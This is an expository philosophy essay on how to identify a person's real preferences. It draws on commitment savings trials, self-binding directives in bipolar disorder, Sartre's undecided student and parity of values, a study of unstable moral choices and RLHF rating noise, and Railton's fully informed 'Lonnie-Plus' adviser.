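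After a year, average savings had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients who received the offer than in the control group. This was about 81 percent of what clients had held at the start. The estimate is imprecise, and the researchers could not distinguish the average gain from that of a third group, whom the bank's marketers had only encouraged to save. The share of clients whose savings grew at all, a measure less sensitive to extreme values, was about 10 percentage points higher in the offer group than in the control group and 6 points higher than in the encouragement group. The account seems to have helped some people, but half of those who opened one never added to their first deposit.

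By then, 110 of the accounts with a target date had reached it, and their owners left the money in all but one. They may still have endorsed their original plan once they were free to abandon it, or some may not have bothered to collect the money, since many accounts held only the minimum deposit of 100 pesos, about $2. J-PAL (2021), a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, reviewed twelve randomised trials of commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

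The phone experiment gives better evidence of what people think of a commitment after living with it. Most participants who could set time limits kept using them. But about 11 percent never set a limit tight enough to constrain them, about 4 percent permanently opted out, and about 42 percent would not give up any money to keep the feature for three more weeks.

Most participants could also "snooze" a limit when they reached it, in some cases after a delay of up to 20 minutes. If people had kept strictly to their limits, they would have cut their use of all apps by about 53 minutes a day, but the actual reduction was 22 minutes. Allcott and colleagues attribute most of the difference to snoozing. Participants kept setting limits for weeks even though they regularly overrode them, so they presumably knew how it felt to be cut off in the middle of an evening. A client opening a savings account,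 by contrast, may only imagine how its restrictions will feel. Those with limits also reported that their actual use was closer to their ideal and that their phones improved their lives more, but the effect on their general wellbeing was too small to distinguish from zero.

Some people want to commit themselves in advance to psychiatric treatment, where the stakes are much higher. In a self-binding directive, a person instructs clinicians, while she is well, to treat her during a future severe episode even if she then refuses. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analysed a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of 932 respondents who reported a professional diagnosis, 77 percent thought such directives were a good idea, 13 percent were ambivalent and 10 percent rejected them.

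The researchers also analysed written reasons from 565 of these people. Of the 463 supporters, 89 percent wrote that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. One, who had disagreed while detained in hospital, wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Of the 65 opponents, 40 percent argued that their thinking was valid when they were unwell, and about half worried about how directives would be written or used. Ambivalent respondents also wrote mainly about these practical worries. One problem is that a directive may be most useful early in an episode, before it is clear that the person has lost the capacity to decide.

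These figures measure approval of the idea of self-binding, not willingness to sign a self-binding document. Fewer than 6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, and respondents read at the start of the question that some people think self-binding is a good idea. An earlier analysis of the same survey, *Why have I not been told about this?*, found that 88 percent wanted to plan their care in advance but 64 percent had not done so. It also found that interest in self-binding was associated with experience of compulsory treatment and with trust in mental health services, so support did not come mainly from people who knew nothing about compulsion.

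### Whether the earlier self should decide

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008) argues that governments and employers should arrange options to make people better off "as judged by themselves". For example, a cafeteria manager might put fruit where customers will see it first. This standard seems to avoid imposing anyone else's values, but it doesn't specify which judgement to use when an office worker chose an apple last week and a Mars bar today.

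Thaler and Sunstein define a bad decision as one that a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. If complete self-control means sticking to one's plans, this definition favours the earlier choice. Similarly, economists often treat β as an error and evaluate a person's options as if β were 1. Ruth's tax form is then worth 8 − 6 = 2, so she should fill it in.

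Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this approach "preference purification" in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016). It identifies and removes the errors in a person's choices, then treats what remains as her true preferences. They object that this assumes everyone has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Suppose a customer takes cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even with perfect information and reasoning, seeing the cake might still make him want it more. This would not be a mistake in logic, so removing all his errors might leave his preferences just as dependent on the display.

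The same argument applies to Ruth's tax form. She can know exactly how much effort and relief to expect and still care more about today than about later. Her change of mind alone doesn't show that this is an error. In a 2018 reply to criticism of this kind, Sunstein accepts that the standard may give no unique answer when an arrangement shapes what people prefer. But he defends using it for people with self-control problems, whom a nudge may help to do what they want.

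One reason to favour the plan is that Ruth supports it for longer than she opposes it. The day before, she wants to fill in the form, and the day after, she would be glad to have done it. She opposes it only while the effort is immediate. Many people also seek to restrict their later choices, which suggests that they don't see their plans as just another passing preference.

But it is easy to choose an apple for next week, because the person choosing gives up nothing today. She may expect more restraint from her later self than is reasonable. Her plan may not be especially calm or well considered either, since hunger affected the advance choices in Amsterdam too. When people bind themselves to a plan, they show what they favour at that time, which the plan already showed. Their approval is more informative if it continues after the restriction has stopped them from doing something they wanted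 to do. Some phone users and some people with bipolar disorder have given evidence of this kind.

The supporters of self-binding directives also have a reason that does not depend on which preference came first. They believe illness damages their ability to make decisions. If they are right, their earlier instructions should take priority because they wrote them when they could think clearly. An office worker who wants chocolate at five in the afternoon has no comparable impairment, so evidence about bipolar disorder does little to show that we should hold her to her earlier choice of an apple.

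### Counting only consistent choices

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to avoid deciding which self is the true one. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they propose that x is better than y for a person only if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the timing, presentation or other circumstances of the choice. If she chooses x over y on one occasion and y over x on another, neither counts as better.

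A ranking of this kind cannot be circular. Suppose that x were better than y, y better than z, and z better than x, and that someone were offered all three. She could not choose y, because x is available, or z, because y is available, or x, because z is available. She would have to choose nothing, but the theory assumes that she chooses something. The rule can therefore guide decisions even when a person's choices are inconsistent, although it will often leave several options unranked.

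In the Amsterdam experiment, about 96 people chose an unhealthy snack both times and about 29 chose fruit both times. Based on these two occasions alone, the rule would rank the snacks for these people but not for the other 75 or so, who switched. Similarly, Ruth would commit in advance, if she could, to a task with a benefit between 6 and 12 but would refuse it on the day, so neither doing it nor skipping it would count as better. The rule would rank doing the task higher only if its benefit was greater than 12.

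Under this cautious rule, a single contrary choice is enough to remove a ranking, so the more we observe of someone's behaviour, the fewer of her options we may be able to rank. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow an analyst to exclude a choice if there is independent evidence, perhaps from brain activity, that the person misunderstood her options. This would help with someone who picked up the wrong packet, but probably not with someone who took a Mars bar because she wanted one. To exclude her choice, we would need to show that something had gone wrong in her decision, and the rule was supposed to let us avoid judging that.

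### Weighing past, present and future selves

Even without present bias, people's values can change for years or permanently. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2017) asks which values someone should use to make decisions when she knows her values have changed or will change. In one of his examples, Fernando can make a binding decision now to give 10 percent of his pension to effective charities after he retires. He wants to do this, but he expects that by then he will prefer to give the money to his children.

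Later preferences can't always settle a choice, as Pettigrew's other cases show. We might tell Fernando to go by what he will want when the money is paid out, but similar advice wouldn't help Cheragh, who has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would find the book disappointing and wish she had never started. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and regret not writing a book she knows would have met them.

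In another case, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting two weeks to conceive would avoid this risk. But if she conceives now, she will probably come to love that child so much that she would not exchange it for any other. She still seems to have a reason to wait. Her later approval would be sincere, but it would result from the decision she is trying to evaluate.

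Pettigrew's solution is to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves in a weighted average:

U = w₁ × U(past) + w₂ × U(present) + w₃ × U(future)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and determine how much each self counts. For simplicity, we can leave out Fernando's past and suppose that he now gives the charities a value of 10 and his children 4, while after retirement he would give the charities 3 and his children 8. If the two selves count equally, the charities score 6.5 and the children 6, so he should sign. If his present self has a weight of 0.4 and his retired self 0.6, the charities score 5.8 and the children 6.4, so he should not sign.

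This method also requires us to compare the strength of desires at different times. In standard decision theory, utility resembles temperature, which we can measure in Celsius or Fahrenheit without changing how hot anything is. We could double both of retired Fernando's numbers, to 6 and 16, and they would still represent the same preferences. But with equal weights, the charities would score 8 and the children 10, which reverses the original advice. To choose between the two scales, we have to know whether Fernando will care about his children more intensely than he now cares about charity, and we can't learn that from how he ranks the options at each age.

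The weights are also hard to choose. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band but has completely lost interest in music and now wants to study physics. When friends invite her to join their band, it seems strange for her to accept just because she wanted it for so long. Yet if past selves count for nothing, a promise or plan someone made last year has no weight of its own once she stops caring about it. Fernando also has to set his weights at some particular age. At forty he may think his present values deserve more weight, and at seventy he may disagree. Watson asked why a desire about one's desires should have special authority, and Fernando could ask the same about his view at forty of how much his seventy-year-old self should count.

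## Sartre's student: having no settled preference

Fernando knows what he wants at forty, even though he expects to want something else at seventy, but some people can't say what they want now. The best-known example comes from *Existentialism is a Humanism* (1946), the text of a lecture that the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre gave in Paris on 29 October 1945.

During the war, one of Sartre's students asked him whether to leave for England and join the Free French forces or stay and help his mother to live. The student wanted to avenge his elder brother, who had died in the German offensive of 1940. His father was quarrelling with his mother and leaned towards collaborating with the Germans. She lived alone with the student, who was her only consolation. He knew that his leaving, and perhaps his death, would plunge her into despair. He also knew that anything he did for her was sure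 to help, while leaving might achieve nothing, because he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp or spend the war filling in forms in England.

Sartre argues that no general principle could decide the matter. The student could follow Christian teaching by loving his neighbour and taking the harder road, but he would still have to decide which road is harder and whether the neighbour is his mother or his fellow soldier. Kant holds that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means, but the student would risk treating those who fought for him as means if he stayed, and his mother as one if he left.

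The student then proposed to trust his feelings. If he loved his mother enough to give up everything else for her, he would stay. Sartre replied that only actually staying could establish that his love was that strong, so the student couldn't use it to decide. An adviser would not help either, because in choosing a priest who supported the Resistance, or one who collaborated, the student would already have chosen the advice. Sartre told him that he was free and must choose, "that is to say, invent".

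### Hidden, equal or missing

The student's hesitation fits three descriptions. He may already prefer one option without knowing it, in which case careful questions might uncover the preference. He may be indifferent because he values the two options equally, and then he could just as well toss a coin. Or he may have no preference yet. Questioning might then lead him to form one, which the questioner could easily mistake for a preference he had all along.

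Sartre's argument would rule out a hidden preference, but it is too strong. A man may stay at home because he is afraid of dying, so staying does not prove that he loves his mother. People also have evidence about their feelings before they act. The student could remember how he had behaved towards his mother for years, or notice that he felt relieved when someone told him the border was closed. Some people who hesitate have a preference they could discover this way.

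Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that this cannot be true of everyone. Suppose you taste a sharp, full-bodied coffee and a soothing, fragrant tea, and judge that neither tastes better to you. You know what both are like, and you are the authority on how things taste to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing. Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee might fade while you drank the tea, as his had when he compared whiskies. Chang replies that the example could use two dresses hanging side by side instead.

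The student's choice is less like this, because he doesn't know what will happen if he leaves. But suppose he learned that he would reach England and fight usefully for three years, and that his mother would survive but be miserable. He might still be unable to say whether he preferred to go or stay. Chang describes a similar case in which a hiring committee studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The members have positive grounds for this judgement, and anyone who thinks they are wrong must explain why careful people so regularly make the same mistake.

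### The small-improvement argument

Indifference is easier to test. If someone is indifferent between two £10 notes, adding a penny to one should make her prefer it. In symbols, if A ∼ B and A⁺ ≻ A, then A⁺ ≻ B. Philosophers use this to argue that people who can't choose between very different options are often not indifferent. Joseph Raz imagined someone choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist, neither of which seems better. Chang offers a similar choice between law and philosophy, then adds $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. The raise improves the legal career but doesn't seem to make it better than the philosophical one, as it would if the two careers had been equally good before.

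We can apply the argument to the student by scoring each option on loyalty to his mother and service to his country. Stay scores 10 for loyalty and 2 for service, and Fight scores 3 and 9. Suppose a neighbour offers to bring his mother extra food, and the local Resistance asks him to carry an occasional message. This gives him a third option, Stay-plus, which scores 10.5 and 2.5.

Stay-plus beats Stay on both scales, so he prefers it to Stay. But neither beats Fight on both, since Fight is still far ahead on country. If he had been indifferent between Stay and Fight, the neighbour's offer would have made him prefer Stay-plus to Fight, so if he still hesitates between those two, he was not indifferent.

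The general rule is that a person prefers x to y only if U(x) > U(y) for every admissible utility function U. An admissible function is any way of scoring the options that the person's values leave open. For example, we could score each option by a weighted average of the student's two scales, where w is the weight he gives to loyalty:

U = w × loyalty + (1 − w) × country

| Option | Loyalty | Country | U if w = 0.4 | U if w = 0.5 | U if w = 0.6 |
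|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 2 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Stay-plus | 10.5 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Fight | 3 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.0 | 5.4 |

If his values allowed only a weight of 0.5, he would be indifferent between Stay and Fight, and he would prefer Stay-plus to both. If his values allow any weight from 0.4 to 0.6, he has no preference between Fight and either way of staying. A larger improvement could still make him prefer staying. If staying scored 11.5 and 3.5, it would beat Fight even at a weight of 0.4, by 6.7 to 6.6.

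Reflection could also settle his preference by ruling out some of the weights. If he became convinced that loyalty deserved a weight of more than 0.5, he would prefer Stay to Fight. Until then, we can't infer a preference from what he does. If he stays, we learn at most that he did not prefer to fight.

One might object that he is wrong to keep hesitating after the neighbour's offer. Chang therefore gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging a particular case. Suppose a legal career pays so badly that it is clearly worse than the philosophical one, and its salary is then raised a dollar at a time until it is clearly better. It seems that a single dollar could never take it from worse to better, so there must be a salary in between at which it is neither. The two careers can't be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents less would make the legal career worse and fifty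 cents more would make it better, so a single dollar would take it from worse to better after all.

### Four explanations

The dollar-by-dollar argument resembles an old puzzle about baldness. No single hair seems to make the difference between being bald and not being bald, yet enough hairs do. The usual explanation is that "bald" is vague and has borderline cases. The philosopher John Broome thinks the same is true of "better than". On his view, it is neither true nor false that staying is better for the student than fighting. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, similarly argues that the small-improvement argument cannot show whether options are truly incomparable or whether we are comparing them with vague words.

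If Broome is right, thinking harder about the same facts won't give the student an answer, just as counting a man's hairs won't settle whether he is bald if he is a borderline case. The student could decide to use "better" more precisely, but he wouldn't be discovering which option was better. Broome's own argument relies on a controversial principle, which is roughly that if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, critics have produced many counterexamples. Other philosophers defend Broome's view on the simpler ground that we have to accept vagueness anyway, so we should not add a more mysterious explanation if we can avoid it.

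Raz thinks the options are incomparable. On his view, it is false that staying is better, false that it is worse and false that the two are equally good, and no other comparison holds between them. Even someone who knew everything could not rank them, so reflection will not help. But the student has good reasons for both options, which Raz thinks are enough to justify either. The student can simply choose, and need not come to believe that what he chose was better.

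With this freedom, the student might give up Stay-plus for Fight, and later give up Fight for Stay. He would have good reasons each time, but he would end up with a worse option than the one he started with. Broome replies that this is not irrational if the student disowns his earlier choice. It would be puzzling only if he endorsed both choices at once.

Chang thinks the options are comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her argument uses a series of ever worse versions of Fight, ending with one in which the student spends the war filling in forms in Algiers while his mother dies of grief. Staying is clearly better than that, so the two are comparable. Each step back up the series improves one feature slightly, and Chang thinks such a small change could not make comparable options incomparable. Staying must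 then be comparable with the original version of Fight too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with", much as the puzzle about baldness exploits the vagueness of "bald".

On Chang's view, choosing can create reasons, which reflection can't do. When a person's existing reasons no longer guide her, she can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself a new reason for it. If the student commits himself to his mother, he gains a reason to stay, which is also a reason against switching back later. This resembles Sartre's advice to invent. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability* (2022), also see the student's dilemma as an opportunity to create an identity and a meaning for his life.

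But Sartre thinks no values exist before people choose them, whereas Chang allows a person to create reasons only after the existing ones run out. So for Chang, the student could not make it reasonable to spend the war selling stolen petrol just by committing himself to it. Chang also has to explain how firmly such a commitment binds the student. If he could withdraw it the next day, it would give him little reason to stay.

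The American philosopher Isaac Levi treats cases like this as unresolved conflicts. As Chang describes his position, staying may still be ranked as better than fighting, worse, or equal to it. All three rankings remain admissible because the considerations behind them still conflict, whereas another view would hold that none of the three is true. Levi's position is close to the general rule above, with its many admissible utility functions. It also leaves room for reflection to settle the matter, although the student may have to act first. If he does, his choice neither reveals nor creates a preference, and he may live with his mother for the rest of the war and still be undecided.

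Reflection could also end in more than one way. The student might come to favour his mother if he thought first about her grief, and his country if he thought first about his brother. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this unpredictability in what a person would want on reflection "spread". This is one of the forms of incompleteness that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes.

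We can't easily tell these explanations apart by watching what he does next. If he stays and grows more certain each year that he was right, he may have discovered a preference he always had, or he may have come to value what he chose because he chose it.

### Answers built on the spot

Sartre's student faced an extreme choice, but people may lack settled preferences about much smaller things. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct their preferences when someone asks for them. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people chose one option but put a higher price on the other. In a typical case, someone chooses a bet with a very good chance of a small prize over a long shot at a larger one, yet asks a higher price to give up the long shot.

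*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects this work with Philip Converse's research on public opinion. In 1964, Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were often almost unrelated. He concluded that many had no opinion and answered anyway. Both here and in construction, the answer looks more settled than it is, but in construction people do have relevant values, which they weigh differently depending on what the question brings to mind.

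Moral choices can be unstable too. For *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people to decide which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, such as the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add and past violent crimes. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people would not recognise them. The researchers analysed only the responses of the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, out of 1,227 who passed the attention checks.

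On average, participants changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6 to 20 percent of the time. A change was any answer that differed from the one the person gave most often to that pair. Someone who tossed a coin would score only about 34 percent over six presentations, so 20 percent is much closer to guessing than it sounds. People changed their answers less when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more when the features were evenly divided. They also tended to change more if they considered more features or thought for longer, which carelessness alone would not easily explain.

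The researchers also tested whether people's values were changing. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave to each feature. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less, though the correlation was only −0.12. This suggests some real change, because random slips alone should produce as much disagreement between neighbouring sessions as between distant ones.

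The 404 participants changed in different ways. The researchers split them at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of their fitted models.

| Answers | Fitted model | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features as time went on |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features, but began with more |
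| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept using many features in much the same way |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept using many features but changed their weights |

Each pattern has at least two explanations. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired. Those who kept changing the weights may have been reconsidering, treating each case separately or answering haphazardly. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation fits a particular person, and recommend also asking people for their reasons. That might help, but people can construct reasons on the spot too, and signs of wavering in the brain may be no easier to interpret. The study also used imaginary patients, and because it lasted only days, it may have missed slower changes of mind.

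Ghafouri and colleagues argue that such instability matters for AI because developers train language models on people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people score or compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the language model to produce replies that the second model scores highly. The method assumes that the ratings express preferences. In PRISM, a collection of such ratings, one person scored the same friendly reply to a greeting at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another scored the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54.

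The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave identical exchanges ratings at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as answers with no preference behind them, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as errors such as careless reading, and 1 as a real but unsettled attitude. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figures don't show how common each kind is among all ratings. They also based the classification partly on subject matter. For example, they counted inconsistent ratings of routine greetings as having no preference behind them because they assumed that such greetings give people nothing to have a preference about.

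A second collection, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful requests to an AI system are. When the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 about 17 percent of the time. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6 percent of requests. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as evidence that the inconsistency is not just random noise. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and this could explain part of the difference. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that removing inconsistent raters would produce a better model.

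They do not recommend discarding every unstable answer. Someone who picks one reply over another in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak preference for it, and developers could reasonably train a model on that preference. But a person like Sartre's student could choose one option just as often without ranking it above the other, if he happened to be reminded of his mother on three days out of four.

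## Lonnie's glass of milk: what a fully informed self would want

Unlike Sartre's student, Lonnie can say what he wants, but he is wrong about whether it would do him good. In Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), Lonnie is travelling abroad, feels homesick and ill, and craves something familiar, a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated, a common problem among tourists that they often can't detect from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Clear fluids would soon help him recover and even ease his homesickness, but he would find them distasteful.

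Lonnie should clearly drink water, and Railton wants to explain why it is good for him even though he doesn't want it. Suppose another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but wants clear fluids. Both men drink what they want, and Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton's explanation is that Tad's desires matched his interests better than Lonnie's did. Lonnie would have stayed ill even if he had been sure that milk was good for him.

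### From Lonnie to Lonnie-Plus

The simplest desire-based theory is that something is good for a person exactly when he wants it. Lonnie's milk is a counterexample, and Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives more dramatic ones. A thirsty man wants to drink from a glass, not knowing that it contains poison. Someone wants to see a man hanged, believing he is the accused, when he is actually the defence lawyer. Knowing the facts would change both desires, apparently for the better. On a full-information account, what is good for a person is therefore what he would want, or want for himself, if he were fully informed and reasoned well.

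Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were to find himself in Lonnie's actual condition. Philosophers call an informed self in this role an ideal adviser. The question isn't simply what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, because his extra knowledge has changed his needs. For example, he has no wish to learn anything more, since he already knows everything, but Lonnie could still benefit from learning about dehydration.

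| Theory | Something is good for Lonnie exactly when | Milk | Learning about dehydration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual desire | Lonnie wants it | Good | Not good, if he isn't curious |
| Informed desire | Lonnie-Plus wants it for himself | Not good | Not good, because he already knows |
| Ideal adviser | Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want it | Not good | Good |

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes a labourer with little education whose informed self has learned mathematics and loves proving difficult theorems. That self's wish to spend the evening on a hard problem is almost no guide to how the labourer should spend his. If the informed self instead advised the labourer, it could take his actual abilities and tastes into account.

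But an adviser can know everything and still not care about the person he advises. Shemmer says that if Lonnie-Plus wanted leisure for himself and toil for Lonnie, we should suspect that he perversely wants Lonnie to suffer. We can't rule this out by requiring the adviser to be benevolent, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to define what is good for someone.

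Railton's wording gives part of an answer. Lonnie-Plus has to imagine being in Lonnie's place, so he would be wishing the toil on himself. It is still unclear which of his new attitudes he should bring with him. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion that the evidence permits but does not require. He wants his former self to convert too, although that would be unreasonable for the former self. Shemmer suggests that an adviser should give only advice he could justify, at least in principle, to someone the actual person has good reason to trust. Lonnie-Plus would pass this test because any pharmacist could follow his reasoning, but the convert might not pass. Shemmer thinks that even this version of the theory conflicts with ordinary ideas about well-being.

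### What Brandt, Lewis and Smith correct

Other philosophers make different improvements to the person before asking what he wants. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt describes "cognitive psychotherapy," in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. He calls a desire rational if it would survive this process or result from it. Someone who avoids dogs because one bit him in childhood might lose his aversion after repeatedly and vividly reminding himself that dogs rarely bite.

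Vivid exposure can also remove desires that don't seem mistaken. A guest who kept picturing the half-digested food in everyone's stomachs might stop wanting to go to dinner parties. Brandt also limits the relevant facts to those available to the science of the person's time. Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when he lives. Smoking would have been as bad for a man in 1850 as for his great-grandson, but only the great-grandson could have learned from science how dangerous it was.

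Lewis (1989) takes valuing something to be a second-order desire, a desire to desire it. On his account, something is a value if we would be disposed to value it after imagining it as fully as possible. His ideal judge needs an accurate sense of what an option would be like but does not have to know every fact. Lonnie might meet this condition by imagining a night of worsening nausea, without learning the chemistry of milk.

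Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) is about reasons for action more generally. On Smith's view, a person has reason to do what their fully rational self would want them to do in their actual circumstances. That self has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Smith thinks correct deliberation includes making one's desires more coherent and unified, which may require adding some desires and dropping others. He also claims that all fully rational advisers would want the same things done in the same circumstances. If they would not, he thinks, there are no reasons of the kind he describes.

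Smith's main evidence for convergence is that argument has sometimes produced wide agreement on moral questions that once divided people. This gives the prediction some support but doesn't show that every difference would disappear. John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks. He could learn everything about grass and other ways to live and still prefer counting. Railton, who does not assume convergence, expects people with different constitutions to have different interests. He accepts that, to flourish, a few may need things that others find wrong or repulsive. In his view, we can condemn such things morally without denying that they are good for those people.

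### Comparing whole lives

Lonnie-Plus only has to compare two drinks. Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) considers harder decisions, such as whether to lead a religious or a secular life, or to work in business or the arts. Each life would change what the person loves and hates, so she can't evaluate them all with the tastes she has now.

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that an adviser has no satisfactory way to learn what he needs to know about such lives. He could read about them, but descriptions may leave out what an experience is like. If so, nobody can fully appreciate a life in a convent without having lived one. He could instead live all the lives in turn, but he would carry his memories from one to the next. In Sobel's example, an adviser who remembers many first kisses from other lives can't experience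 another the way someone who had never kissed anybody would.

Suppose, then, that the adviser forgets each life before he begins the next. Every first kiss will now feel like a first kiss, but he still has to compare the lives at some point. He could give a verdict at the end of each life, but as a nun he would prefer the convent, and as an actress he would prefer the theatre. Neither verdict is obviously the right one. To average them, we would have to know whether the nun or the actress cares more, which is the problem we met with Fernando's values before and after retirement. The adviser could wait until all his memories return, but he would then judge both lives as someone who had lived hundreds, which neither the nun nor the actress has done.

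Critics have challenged several of these steps. In *Against utilitarianism*, an online review of the debate, Gwern reports Anton Tupa's reply that an adviser could judge a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. For example, a midwife who has never given birth can often tell that one labour was harder than another. This seems right for many comparisons, but less so for whether a particular person would come to find years of prayer rich or empty. Stephen Campbell replies that the adviser could compare lives two at a time and produce a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. He points out, half-seriously, that people already do this with ice cream.

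Gwern also thinks Sobel demands too much by requiring that the adviser never make a mistake, since no judge could meet that standard under any ethical theory. This would be a good reply if the adviser were estimating an independent fact about which life was better. But if a life is better because the adviser prefers it, there is no such fact for him to get approximately right. One of Gwern's readers avoids this difficulty by suggesting that if some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and some another, perhaps neither is better for her. The theory would then rank one life above another only when all her informed selves agreed, much as Sartre's student has a preference only where every admissible set of weights gives the same result.

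Rosati argues that the adviser is incoherent as a person. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review, choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes much as they were, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness means either developing certain sensibilities or stifling them. Normally, a person must have a certain character to fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that he had no personality of his own on which to base a preference.

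Norlin replies that Rosati shows such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. Gerald Beaulieu argued in a 1997 thesis that an adviser with a good enough memory could appreciate conflicting points of view. People do something similar on a small scale when they remember how much an old ambition once meant to them. But an atheist who was religious in his youth may remember his devotion accurately and still find it embarrassing. So an adviser could remember how he once felt without knowing whether to side with that feeling now.

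Loeb adds that a human would need many lifetimes to learn enough, and that a person's verdict might keep changing as more information came in. A defender can stipulate a mind without these limits, but Loeb objects that it would break the laws of human psychology. Gwern answers that physics permits such a mind. Railton had suggested building up to full information in small steps. We can say with some confidence how Lonnie's desires would change if he learned about milk, and we might continue one belief at a time until we reached Lonnie-Plus. Railton admits that this works only if the order of the steps doesn't affect the final result, which he calls a "big 'if'". For people like Sartre's student, whose preference might depend on what he thought about first, the method could lead to more than one adviser.

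### Whether the adviser speaks for the person

Even if an all-knowing adviser were possible, Rosati doubts that the actual person would have to care about the advice. A woman who freely points out her friends' faults may lack the empathy to understand how much this hurts them. Her adviser, a fully informed version of her, would need that empathy and so would want her to be gentler, but she might not care what this empathetic stranger wants. Someone who hates chocolate need not order chocolate pie because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. Loeb similarly doubts that the wishes of someone so unlike us could bear on our good, even if those wishes are about us.

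The chocolate comparison works better against a theory based on what the informed self wants for herself. An ideal adviser would know that the actual person hates chocolate and so would not recommend the pie. The tactless woman is a harder case, because her adviser might want her to change for her friends' sake and not for hers. Rosati allows that an adviser's view can still have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to want a better-informed view. If the woman wondered why her friends had stopped calling, the adviser would be answering a question she already had. Norlin thinks it is an empirical question whether people would care what their advisers wanted.

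Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her present motives, which may conflict with her ideals about what kind of person to be. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of what motivates her. If the tactless woman has always admired kind people, her adviser can appeal to that admiration even though it has never affected how she speaks.

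Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, describes David, who, like Lonnie, is miserable abroad. He thinks of turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose he has no feeling for music but would become a fan if he were fully informed. Zhuang finds it counterintuitive that the festival would be good for David, since he wouldn't enjoy it as he is now.

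Railton could reply that this depends on how quickly David can acquire the taste. He counts Lonnie's ability to acquire new tastes among the facts that determine Lonnie's interests. The festival would probably do David good if he would love the music within ten minutes, but if he would need three years of lessons to enjoy it, he would probably have a miserable evening, and an adviser imagining himself in David's place would know that.

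### Why correct desires at all?

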